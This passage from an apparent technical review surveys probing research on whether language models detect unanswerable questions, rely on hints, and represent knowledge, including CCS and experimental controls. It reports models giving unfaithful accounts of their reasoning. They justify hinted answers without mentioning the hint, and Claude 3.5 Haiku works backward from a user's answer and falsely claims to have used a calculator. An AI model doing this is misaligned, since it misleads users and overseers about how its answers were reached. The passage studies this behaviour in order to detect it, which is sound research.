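| Source of direction | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83 | 91 | 77 | 77 |
| RepLiQA | 81 | 96 | 78 | 75 |
| Natural Questions | 80 | 91 | 79 | 58 |
| MuSiQue | 83 | 91 | 77 | 77 |

Apart from the score of 58, the results depend far more on the test dataset than on the source of the direction. This is good evidence that the four directions have much in common. The results are weaker evidence that a difference in means transfers better than a trained classifier, because the classifier didn't get a new threshold for each dataset.

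The experimenters also sorted 100 of the direction's errors by hand. They attributed 53 to the direction and 26 to wrong labels. In another 12, the passage contained the answer but didn't present it as an answer to the question. For example, one question asked for the top five leadership positions in the House of Representatives, and the passage listed the Speaker and the party leaders and whips as people who receive special offices. The direction marked the question as unanswerable even though the passage contained all five titles.

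Steering along the direction at the highest strength made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Steering the opposite way reduced abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. The direction can control the reply, but some effect was expected because step 3 selected it for raising the probability of "un".

### Sparse features and weaker transfer

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for single features that separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They used existing autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2. They searched for the best features using 2,000 SQuAD questions. At layer 31, the best features were about 80% accurate on new SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on the activations.

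Transfer was erratic. Several features and the probe did well on equations in which one variable might lack a value. A few features did as well as the probe on IDK, a dataset in the style of SQuAD. The top features did badly on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. Small changes in the training data also greatly affected how well the probes transferred, but rewording the prompt in five ways had little effect on either method.

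When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found single features with more than 80% accuracy on each, but these weren't the features they had found on SQuAD. Combining several SQuAD features improved results on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. So a feature that ranks first on one dataset may be specific to the form of that dataset's questions.

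The test sets help explain the uneven results. In the equation task, the model has to complete "n * t" after reading values for n and u. It can detect the problem just by checking whether "t" has appeared before. The celebrity task tests whether the model knows the age of Gerard Butler, a famous actor, or Tania Scott, an invented one, and neither passage gives an age. A feature that succeeds here is probably responding to a familiar name, as the known-entity features in Gemma do. BoolQ is closer to reading comprehension, since a model can't copy a phrase and has to infer from the renewal of *Grey's Anatomy* for a fifteenth season that the fourteenth wasn't the last. The SQuAD features may transfer poorly because they depend on a quotable answer, although the wording and quality of BoolQ's unanswerable questions could also be responsible.

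In more recent models, probes transfer more consistently between datasets when the missing information is of the same kind. *Knowing When Not to Answer* trained probes on SQuAD 2.0 and tested them on MuSiQue, and vice versa, in six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. AUROC, the probability that a random unanswerable question scores higher than a random answerable one, ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, where chance is 0.5. Transfer between passages that lack the answer and mathematical problems that lack a quantity depended heavily on the model and layer. At one choice of layer, AUROC for transfer between MuSiQue and one of the mathematical datasets ranged from 0.17 to 0.90, so some probes usually scored answerable questions higher than unanswerable ones.

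### What the direction might track

A direction that separates the two kinds of question well could track whether the answer is present, whether the question and passage share a topic, whether the model is confident, or whether the model is about to decline to answer. These usually occur together, so high classification accuracy doesn't show which of them the direction tracks.

Shared topic is the easiest alternative explanation to test. SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions use the vocabulary of their passages, so word overlap barely separates them from the answerable ones, but probes and directions can tell the two apart. The version of MuSiQue in *Knowing When Not to Answer* presents each question twice, once with all the paragraphs it needs and once with a closely related paragraph in place of a necessary one. A classifier given only word counts scored no better than chance on it. General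 overlap therefore can't explain these results, but a finer match might, such as a sentence that repeats the question's main verb and names beside a word of the type the question asks for.

The direction may track an imminent refusal in some experiments but not in others. This is especially plausible for the 2025 direction, because the prompt defined the refusal, the experimenters took the activation just before the reply, and they selected the direction by its effect on the refusal's first token. Steering made the models abstain on answerable questions almost as often as on unanswerable ones. This doesn't settle the matter, because if the vector instead represented that the answer was missing, steering with it would also have made a model that followed the prompt abstain on both.

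The 2023 classifiers worked in models that went on to answer, which is evidence against the idea that they were detecting a refusal signal. However, when Slobodkin and colleagues kept several candidate replies for each question, the lower-ranked ones often included an admission that the question was unanswerable. The classifiers may have detected a tendency to abstain that was too weak to determine the output.

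*Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It uses 2,391 questions with invented names, each with three sets of five documents. One set contains the answer, one does not, and one contains two conflicting answers. When prompted in several ways to flag insufficient or conflicting documents, Qwen3.5-9B had an accuracy of 0.32 to 0.34, about what it would get by always answering. A linear classifier on one layer's activations reached 0.91. For OLMo-2-1B, the classifier reached 0.75 on the base version and 0.78 on the instruction-tuned version. The base version hasn't been through the training that teaches assistants to refuse, so an impending refusal is unlikely to explain the classifier's accuracy in these models.

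The results on conflicting documents are also evidence against a direction that records only whether an answer is present, since both the answerable and the conflicting sets contain one. In three of the better models, the classifier correctly identified 84% to 94% of the conflicts. This could be because the models are less confident when two candidate answers compete. A simpler explanation is that the classifier may have detected two nearly identical documents, since Huq and colleagues made each conflict by copying the document with the answer and changing one name.

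Confidence is a harder confound to exclude. Chen and colleagues built a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by subtracting its activations on insufficient passages from those on sufficient ones, then tested it on other datasets. It ranked the sufficient passages higher in 71% of SQuAD pairs and 70% of MuSiQue pairs, but in only 58% of pairs from NeoQA, which uses invented news. Four methods that judge sufficiency from the model's generated answer also did worst on NeoQA, at 50% to 52%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the model's confidence in unsupported answers. A direction that partly measured confidence should also do worst there, as this one did. Another possible explanation is that the model received only five passages at a time, which may have left out the decisive one in large sets. Confidence also can't fully explain the results, because on MuSiQue the direction reached 70%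 and the best of the four methods only 57%.

After recalibration, the 2025 directions detected unanswerable questions in SelfAware, a dataset that includes philosophical and subjective questions, with F1 scores of 71 to 79. These questions come without a passage from which an answer could be missing, so the result seems to favour confidence or refusal as the explanation. But SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports that word counts alone separate them with an AUROC of 0.94. The transfer may therefore depend on how the questions are phrased.

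A general signal for having enough information should also work in conversation. *Knowing When Not to Answer* took probes trained on single questions and tested them on tasks in which a user reveals one requirement per message. In three of the four models, the probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and late layers, where they had worked best on single questions. Across all four models, they indicated that the information was complete one to two messages too early in 74% to 98% of conversations. The probes therefore detect something more specific than whether the model has enough information.

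These directions most likely mix several signals in proportions that depend on the prompt and the dataset. On well-matched pairs, part of the mixture seems to reflect whether the passage contains the answer.

### Presence without content

A model sometimes has to understand a passage to tell whether it contains the answer. For example, it has to keep track of the order of the periods to recognise that the passage on Norman architecture doesn't include what followed Early Gothic. In easier cases, its retrieval heads may only need to find a word to copy. In both cases, the direction records whether the model found an answer, not the facts it used to decide. If the passage is changed so that Ines arrives at seven instead of six, the question is still answerable, so the score should stay the same. A direction for answerability therefore fails the second test of comprehension.

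The comparison also removes much of the comprehension an experimenter would want to find. A careful reader understands version D as fully as version B. She knows from D that Ines came after closing time and that the text doesn't give the hour. She learns the same things about the museum and the order of events from both versions, so subtracting one from the other tends to cancel that knowledge.

In SQuAD 2.0, the answerable and unanswerable questions in a pair can share one passage. If the passage comes first, the activations on its tokens are identical for both questions, so subtracting them cancels everything the model encoded about the passage at those tokens. The remaining difference arises only once the model reads the question, and it concerns the fit between the question and the passage.

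## Questions asked with an answer already in the prompt

A prompt can also supply an answer outside the passage. A user may say what they think the answer is, or an earlier message may contain it. Researchers call this addition a hint, and they can compare a model's answers with and without it because the question stays the same. Most hint experiments use exam or reasoning questions without a passage, so they don't test reading directly. But both hint and reading experiments need a way to tell whether a model took a supplied answer from the prompt or would have reached it anyway.

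Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning doesn't reliably show whether a model followed a hint in the prompt, because a model that did so often justifies the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

### A hint for every option

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked models multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with a hint for each option. A question with four options therefore gave five prompts. The models were Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from MMLU (a broad exam), ARC-Challenge (science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and AQuA (algebra). There were three kinds of hint:

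- A sycophancy hint tells the model that an expert indicates a particular answer.
- A consistency hint makes it look as if the model has already given that answer, then asks it to explain its reasoning.
- A metadata hint places the answer inside a tag named "correct-choice".

Mirtaheri and Belkin sorted each response by comparing it with the same model's answer to the unhinted question. If the model chose A without a hint, the categories are:

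| Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | motivated |
| C | A | resistant |
| A | A | aligned |

A model could also switch from A to D when the hint was B, but this was uncommon. "Motivated" describes only a switch to the hinted answer.

Consistency hints produced the most motivated responses and metadata hints the fewest. Models resisted hints most often on algebra and followed them more often on everyday knowledge. Gemma, the smallest model, had a higher share of motivated responses than the other two.

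The experimenters then trained probes on the activations, using separate questions for training and testing. They left out responses whose reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata", but didn't apply this filter to consistency hints, which don't present the answer as a named cue. Their main probe, a Recursive Feature Machine, scores an activation by its similarity to labelled examples and repeatedly adjusts which directions count most towards similarity. It usually did better than a linear probe, so the signal it detects may not correspond to a single direction in activation space.

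### Recovering the hinted option

One probe predicted which option the hint had suggested from only the activation at the last token of the reasoning. In Qwen and Gemma, its accuracy was above 86% in every setting, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. Its accuracy was lower in Llama but still well above chance. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, an earlier experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also found that the hinted option was predictable at this point.

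The probe worked even when the model's answer didn't follow the hint, so it was not just detecting the answer the model was about to give. A hint's presence in the activations is therefore no evidence that the model used it, as with the extraction head that attends to planted answers.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked sycophancy hints through Qwen's reasoning on MMLU questions. At layer 20, the probe's accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (0.25) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hint as it approaches its answer.

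The choice of tokens may partly explain the U shape. At the start and end of the reasoning, the model is at a similar point in every response. Halfway through, one response may be at "therefore" and another at a number, so the probe's inputs vary much more in irrelevant ways. Later tokens can still attend to the hint in the prompt, so a low score in the middle doesn't mean that the model has lost access to it. The rise at the end is therefore better established than its explanation. The detailed curve covers only one model, one dataset and one kind of hint.

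### Motivated and aligned answers

Comparing motivated with aligned responses is more useful than comparing passages with and without an answer. Motivated and aligned responses both follow a prompt that contains a hint, and both end in the hinted answer. They differ in whether the model would have given a different answer without the hint. Neither the presence of the answer nor the fact that the model is about to repeat it can explain a difference between the two groups. Both explanations remain possible when only one set of passages contains an answer.

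At the end of the reasoning, the probes separated motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The advantage was clear for Qwen and Gemma and smaller for Llama. Before the reasoning began, the probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text. The activations therefore contain useful information. However, the probes had learned from thousands of labelled responses, whereas GPT-5-nano had only a description of the task and the hint, so the comparison doesn't show that the written reasoning lacks this information.

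In a harder version of the early test, the probe had to distinguish motivated responses from a combined group of aligned and resistant ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 when averaged by dataset or by kind of hint, so some of what determines whether a model will follow a hint is present before it starts writing.

### Does the probe detect difficult questions?

A model is easier to sway when it is unsure, so the probes might detect difficult questions rather than the influence of a hint. This is a serious possibility because motivated responses come only from questions on which the model can be swayed, while almost every question contributes one aligned response, from the prompt that hints at the model's own answer.

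Suppose that a model answers 100 questions with four options each. It never changes its answer on 60 of them, and it follows every hint on the other 40. These invented figures give the following responses:

| Type of question | Aligned | Motivated | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 on which the model never switches | 60 | 0 | 180 |
| 40 on which it always follows the hint | 40 | 120 | 0 |

A probe that perfectly identified the second type of question, but had no information about the hint, would separate motivated from aligned responses with an AUROC of 0.80, and motivated responses from the other two categories combined with an AUROC of 0.93. Real questions don't divide so neatly, but even a rough measure of difficulty could account for scores in the reported range.

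Mirtaheri and Belkin report no comparison that matches the groups for difficulty. The model rarely switched to options that the hint didn't suggest, which is evidence against a different objection, that any extra text would have disturbed its answer. If that were so, it should have switched to unhinted options more often. But the probes could still be detecting difficulty rather than the hint's influence, because a hint can steer the model precisely on the questions it finds difficult. The differences between datasets are ambiguous in the same way. The model might resist hints more on algebra because it can calculate the answer and be sure of it.

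The experiment's design allows a better test, which is to take a question that has produced both an aligned and a motivated response and check whether the probe scores the motivated one higher. Both responses answer the same question, so a probe that detected only the question's difficulty would be right half the time.

Even this comparison does not control for whether the answer is correct. If the model's unhinted answers are mostly right, its aligned answers are mostly right too, and its motivated answers are mostly wrong. A probe might only detect that the hinted option is implausible. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that models may process correct and misleading hints differently. Comparing motivated with resistant responses to the same question would help, because in both the hint contradicts the model's unhinted answer.

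### Answers that precede the reasoning

The early probes would be easier to understand if models already had an answer of their own before they began to reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such answers without using hints, in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. They took activations at the last token before the reasoning and computed a difference-in-means direction between questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no". The option letters were in random order, so the direction couldn't depend on a preference for A or B.

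| Task | AUROC for the final answer, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Detecting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging social conduct | 0.993–0.998 |
| Judging statements about sports | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

Gemma 2 2B answered only 77.2% of the anachronism questions correctly after reasoning, yet the direction predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.997. The direction must therefore track more than whether a statement contains an anachronism, because that alone would not predict the model's wrong answers.

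Logical deduction is the most useful exception for interpretation. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on these questions from 65.4% to 89.6%, and the model's answer was harder to predict before it reasoned. The model seems to work out more of the answer while it writes. The same is probably true of reading questions that require several inferences, so an experimenter who records activations only at the end of the prompt could miss much of this reasoning.

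A model can reach an answer before it writes out its reasoning and still change that answer when given someone else's reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronisms task.

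Adding the direction to a model's activations while it reasoned also changed its answers, more often than adding a random direction of equal length did. In one case the altered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer the experimenters were pushing it towards. The effects were small in a model trained for reasoning. These results make it plausible that models given a hint sometimes have an answer before they write the justification, though Cox and colleagues did not test hints.

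### A calculation traced backwards

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced one hinted answer in more detail. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5. The prompt added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine, at least not directly, but its written reasoning gave a value of 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

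To find where 0.8 came from, the experimenters used a replacement model, in which features that people can interpret approximate the work of the original model's multi-layer perceptrons. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how these features affect one another and the output. The graph ran backwards from the user's answer:

1. Features for "4" became active because of the suggested answer.
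2. Features for "5" became active because of the multiplication that comes next.
3. Together they activated features for dividing 4 by 5, which gives 0.8.
4. These features raised the probability that the model would write a number beginning with 8 after the decimal point.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. Changing the suggested answer also changed the reasoning, which consistently arrived at the new suggestion.

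For comparison, researchers asked the model for the square root of 0.64, which is also 0.8. The graph showed the model using the square root of 64, and it gave the right answer whatever the user suggested. The same number can therefore appear in written reasoning because the model calculated it or because it worked backward from the user's answer. When the cosine problem came without a suggested answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

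The contrast between the two hinted problems is much like the one between motivated and resistant responses, except that its mechanism has been traced. It also clearly shows the dependence on difficulty, since the model followed the hint on the problem it couldn't solve. A problem's difficulty may be why the hint influences the model, so the two are not always rival explanations, but they are still different things for a probe to detect.

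This is one example, and the experimenters had a clear idea of what they were looking for. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on the suggested answer. That is a serious gap in a reading experiment, because much of the task is choosing which part of the text to use.

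### Reasoning that computes and reasoning that rationalises

Tracing each answer by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to tell whether written reasoning contributes to an answer. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, distinguish reasoning that is part of the computation from reasoning that only rationalises its result. They test this by inserting flawed steps halfway through the reasoning. If the model then performs much worse, they call the case hard and assume that the model was relying on its reasoning. If the flawed steps have little effect, they call the case easy, and the reasoning probably did not contribute to the answer.

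They applied this to Qwen 3-4B with requests for music playlists, some of them harmful or hateful. They derived a difference-in-means direction from pairs of safe and unsafe requests, then measured how closely the average activation at each reasoning step aligned with it. The inserted steps had a small, brief effect on this alignment in easy cases, but shifted it for several steps in hard cases.

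The result fits the distinction but is partly built into the method. The experimenters classified cases as hard when the inserted steps changed the model's decision, and they chose the direction because it could suppress refusals. A lasting change in the decision should therefore appear as a lasting change along the direction. The difference would be more informative if it were measured along a direction unrelated to refusal, such as one for a fact used in the reasoning.

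A model can also leave a hint out of its written reasoning without rationalising. The hint might prompt it to examine an option and find good reasons for it, in which case the reasoning would be incomplete but could still have contributed to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint-based tests overstate how unfaithful written reasoning is. That objection affects what the label "motivated" implies, but the answer still changed when the hint was added.

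### Appending each candidate answer

An older design puts an answer after the question in both inputs. For example, both inputs would contain version A of the museum passage and ask whether Ines arrived at six, but one would end in "Yes" and the other in "No", so only one would have the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used such pairs to look for what a model knows without using labels for the correct answers.

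Averaging the differences, as in the earlier designs, would not work here. "Yes" is right for some questions and "No" for others, so the part of the difference that reflects truth changes sign and tends to cancel. What survives in the average is the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". Burns and colleagues therefore remove the average and keep the rest. They subtract the mean activation of all "Yes" inputs from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No":

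ãᵢ⁺ = aᵢ⁺ − μ⁺

ãᵢ⁻ = aᵢ⁻ − μ⁻

The difference within a pair is then dᵢ − v, which is exactly what averaging into a direction would have discarded.

The next step is to train a probe that turns each adjusted activation into a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability that the input is true. Because there are no labels, the training relies on two logical requirements. The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for the probe that minimises

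L = (1/N) Σ { [pᵢ⁺ − (1 − pᵢ⁻)]² + [min(pᵢ⁺, pᵢ⁻)]² }

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises indecision. If a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gave every input 0.5 would be perfectly consistent, but its second term would be 0.25. To answer a question, the method averages pᵢ⁺ and 1 − pᵢ⁻, which gives 0.85 in the first example. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the more accurate one.

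CCS was 71.2% accurate across ten datasets and the five models in the main average. The models' own answers, adjusted for any general preference between the two labels, were 67.2% accurate, and a classifier trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the misleading answers changed the model's output without removing the information CCS was using.

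### Knowledge or the most prominent difference

Even when CCS is accurate, its two logical requirements may not be the reason it finds knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues, who ran the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, proved that a probe can satisfy the formula perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could set pᵢ⁺ = h and pᵢ⁻ = 1 − h, where h is 1 if the question mentions a museum and 0 otherwise. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so L is zero, even though h has nothing to do with the right answer.

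The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. In the banana experiment, training did find them. When CCS was run repeatedly from different random starting values, many of the resulting probes separated the two added words perfectly. The most prominent remaining difference between the activations seems to matter more than the formula. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS gave similar predictions to principal component analysis, which ignores the logical requirements.

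Their experiments with the character Alice combined a sycophancy hint with an appended answer. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion before the candidate answer. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's verdict.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes could have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared in both places. Induction heads, which match repeated tokens, could provide this signal without the model understanding who thinks what. The results therefore don't establish that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. A contrast pair in a reading experiment has the same weakness whenever one of the candidate answers also appears in the passage.

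Another experiment avoided this repetition. In the examples, Alice classified the topics of texts correctly, except that she deliberately mislabeled those about companies because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would have given. A repeated label can't explain this, but the probes might have followed the pattern of the examples without representing Alice's reasons. Principal component analysis remained accurate, so the character's opinion was not always the most prominent difference.

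*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the assumption behind CCS explicit. Subtracting the two means removes the most prominent difference, which is between the appended words. CCS then depends on knowledge being the next most prominent difference, which isn't guaranteed.

### Adding the opposite statement

One response is to demand more consistency. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) pair each statement with an opposing one and append "Yes" and "No" to both. They studied harmful and safe statements. In the museum example, the statements would be that Ines arrived at six and that she did not, and each would appear once with "Yes" and once with "No". A model that accepts the first statement should reject the second.

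After training an ordinary CCS probe, they check the four values with two measures. One of them, the Contradiction Index, is

CI = p(S⁺) · p(N⁺) + p(S⁻) · p(N⁻)

S is the statement, N is its opposite, and the signs stand for "Yes" and "No". The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If p(S⁺) is 0.92, p(N⁺) is 0.11, p(S⁻) is 0.08 and p(N⁻) is 0.89, the index is about 0.17. The other measure, Polar Consistency, compares the probe's value for accepting a statement with its value for rejecting the opposite. It is close to zero when the two values match and negative when the probe's preference reverses between "Yes" and "No".

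Sadiekh and colleagues applied these measures to 16 models. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which removes the opposition but keeps the sentence about the same length. In the larger models, this changed the Contradiction Index by an average of 0.322, compared with 0.073 when they changed how the pairs were constructed. The word "not" occurred in 52.8% of harmful statements and 47.5% of safe ones, so its presence alone could hardly have separated them. The control is therefore reasonable evidence that the probes respond to negation in combination with the rest of the sentence.

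The measures themselves are less decisive. A probe that gave all four inputs a score of 0.5 would have a seemingly ideal Polar Consistency of zero and a Contradiction Index of 0.5. For the larger models' layers that separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy, the median Contradiction Index was 0.410, not far below the 0.5 of that uninformative probe. Only 28% of the larger models' layers reached this accuracy on the two main datasets.

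The extra requirement also doesn't rule out a probe that tracks the opinion of someone in the prompt. If Alice thinks that Ines arrived at six, she should also reject the statement that Ines did not, so a probe that tracked Alice's view would pass the test as easily as one that tracked the facts in the passage. Farquhar and colleagues expected any method that relies on consistency to have this problem, because other people's beliefs can be consistent too.

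## Controls that separate comprehension from copying

Comparing several well-chosen versions of the museum passage can distinguish a feature that represents the passage's facts from one that responds to a repeated word. Suppose a model has one feature that responds to the word "six", which the model could use for copying, and another that responds when Ines arrives at six o'clock. The values below are invented.

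| Version | How the second sentence continues after "Ines arrived" | Copying feature | Arrival feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | an hour after it closed | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | some time after it closed, at six | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | an hour after it closed, at six | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| D | some time after it closed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E | some time after it closed, with six friends | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Subtracting one version from another gives these differences:

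| Subtraction | Copying feature | Arrival feature |
|---|---|---|
| C − A | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| B − D | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A − D | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| E − D | 0.8 | 0.0 |

C − A finds only the copying feature, even though it looks like the most careful comparison. The two passages differ only in the words "at six", and a reader could already infer the hour from version A, so the arrival feature has the same value in both and cancels. B − D finds both features at nearly equal strength and cannot distinguish them. E − D identifies the copying feature, because version E introduces the word "six" without giving the answer. A − D isolates the arrival feature, because neither passage contains "six".

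A − D still contains the difference between "an hour" and "some time", so a feature that only responds to "an hour" would also have a difference of 0.7. The experimenter can test for this by making the museum close at four instead of five, which changes the right answer to five but keeps the clue words the same.

| Closing time | Clue | Right answer | Arrival-at-six feature | "An hour" feature | "Five" feature |
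|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| five | an hour after | six | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| four | an hour after | five | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| five | some time after | none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| four | some time after | none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Subtracting the second row from the first cancels the "an hour" feature, but the closing time has changed from "five" to "four", so the "five" feature now appears in the difference. Subtracting the fourth row from the third shows how much of the difference comes from the closing time alone. With subscripts for the closing time, the full comparison is

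(A₅ − A₄) − (D₅ − D₄)

It gives 0.7 for the arrival feature and zero for the other two. A feature that responds only when "five" and "an hour" occur together would also pass this test, so the experimenter needs another passage that reaches the same answer from different numbers. If the museum closes at four and Ines arrives two hours later, she again arrives at six, and the arrival feature should return to 0.8. A feature that responds to any sum equal to six would pass this test too, but a passage in which Ines brings five friends and is joined by one more would distinguish it from the arrival feature.

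### Seven controls on the text

The table below applies the same reasoning to a candidate, a feature or direction that may represent Ines's arrival at six, based on a first comparison. Its entries follow from the definitions of copying and comprehension, not from experiments.

| Control | Example | If the candidate reflects copying of "six" | If it reflects comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer word in an irrelevant role | version E | active | inactive |
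| Wrong supplied answer | version A after a user's claim that Ines arrived at seven | inactive, while a similar candidate for "seven" is active | active |
| Reworded or translated answer | version B with "18:00" or "a las seis" | inactive | active |
| Paraphrased passage | "Ines turned up sixty minutes after the doors shut" | inactive | active |
| Changed facts | version A with the museum closing at four | inactive before and after the change | active before, inactive after |
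| Question without the passage | the question alone | inactive | inactive |
| Invented facts | version B, with Ines in place of a famous general | active | active |

Version E rules out a feature that responds to "six" in any role, but not one that responds to six as an hour of the day, because version E uses "six" to count friends. Adding "The café shuts at six" to version D is a harder test, since the text then includes six as an hour, but as the café's closing time.

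When the prompt supplies a wrong answer, the model may represent both the correct hour, as a fact about Ines, and the wrong hour, as the user's claim, so the experimenter should look for both. If the candidate for six becomes inactive, the result is ambiguous, because the model may never have worked out the hour or may have worked it out and then deferred to the user.

A model can still copy the concept when the answer is reworded or translated, so a translated version E is useful too. If the candidate activates on "con seis amigos", it probably responds to the number six in any language.

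A paraphrase of version A mainly tests whether a candidate depends on cues in the wording, since neither wording contains "six". A candidate that depends on the phrase "an hour" will be inactive for "sixty minutes". But a candidate can also be inactive because the paraphrase is harder to understand, since the model has to connect the doors shutting with the museum closing. The experimenter should use several paraphrases and check that the model still answers correctly. Changing the facts is a stronger test, but the candidate could still be a feature for word combinations or sums.

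The last two controls test for recall and don't distinguish copying from comprehension. If the candidate is active for the question alone, the model is probably recalling or guessing the answer. If it is inactive, recall is still possible, because a passage about a battle may prompt the model to recall a date that the question alone did not. Invented facts rule out recall of the particular fact, but a model can still guess from what it knows about museums.

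### Testing "reasoning features" with inserted words

Ma and colleagues ran the best-developed test of this kind, although they studied reasoning rather than comprehension. Several groups had compared how SAE features responded to written-out reasoning and to other text, and had interpreted the features that differed most as reasoning features. But written reasoning also contains many words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that responds to one of these words would rank highly too.

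They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three conditions. It must be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text, stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and keep its value when a paraphrase preserves the reasoning. The second condition corresponds to version E, and the third to the paraphrased passage.

The reasoning texts came from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard mathematical problems with worked reasoning, and from a collection of 6,000 general questions and answers. The other texts came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. The experimenters sampled 1,000 texts from each source and divided them into pieces of 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest value in each piece. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the standardised difference gⱼ defined earlier, and kept the top 100. The average d of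 these 100 features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 in the main configurations, which by convention is a medium to large difference.

The token-injection test has four steps:

1. Find the tokens on which the feature has its highest average value in the reasoning texts.
2. Insert three of them into pieces of ordinary text, at the start, spread throughout or in place of random words. Other variants insert short sequences of tokens, or tokens with the words that usually precede them.
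3. Compute Cohen's d between 500 altered pieces and 500 unaltered ones.
4. Classify the feature by the variant with the largest effect.

A feature is token-driven if d is at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5 and weakly token-driven from 0.2. The first two categories also require p < 0.01 and the third p < 0.05. All other features count as context-dependent. These are some of the results for the mathematical texts:

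| Model and layer | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

Ma and colleagues ran 22 configurations. In the 14 main ones, inserted tokens triggered between 45% and 90% of the candidates at least weakly. The other eight used different models or ranking measures, and across all 22 the range was 43% to 96%.

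These percentages combine strong and weak effects. In Gemma 2 2B, inserted tokens had a large effect on only two of the 100 candidates. In Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, they raised the candidates' mean activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 for reasoning text. The medians were further apart, at 68.5 for the altered text and 144.2 for reasoning text. The test shows that a few tokens are often enough to raise a feature's activation, but not that the feature responds only to those tokens.

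The contrast was also loose. Worked mathematics and web text differ in subject, format and vocabulary, so it is unsurprising that many of the top features responded to words. Carefully matched reading passages would probably produce fewer such features, but they might still produce some.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

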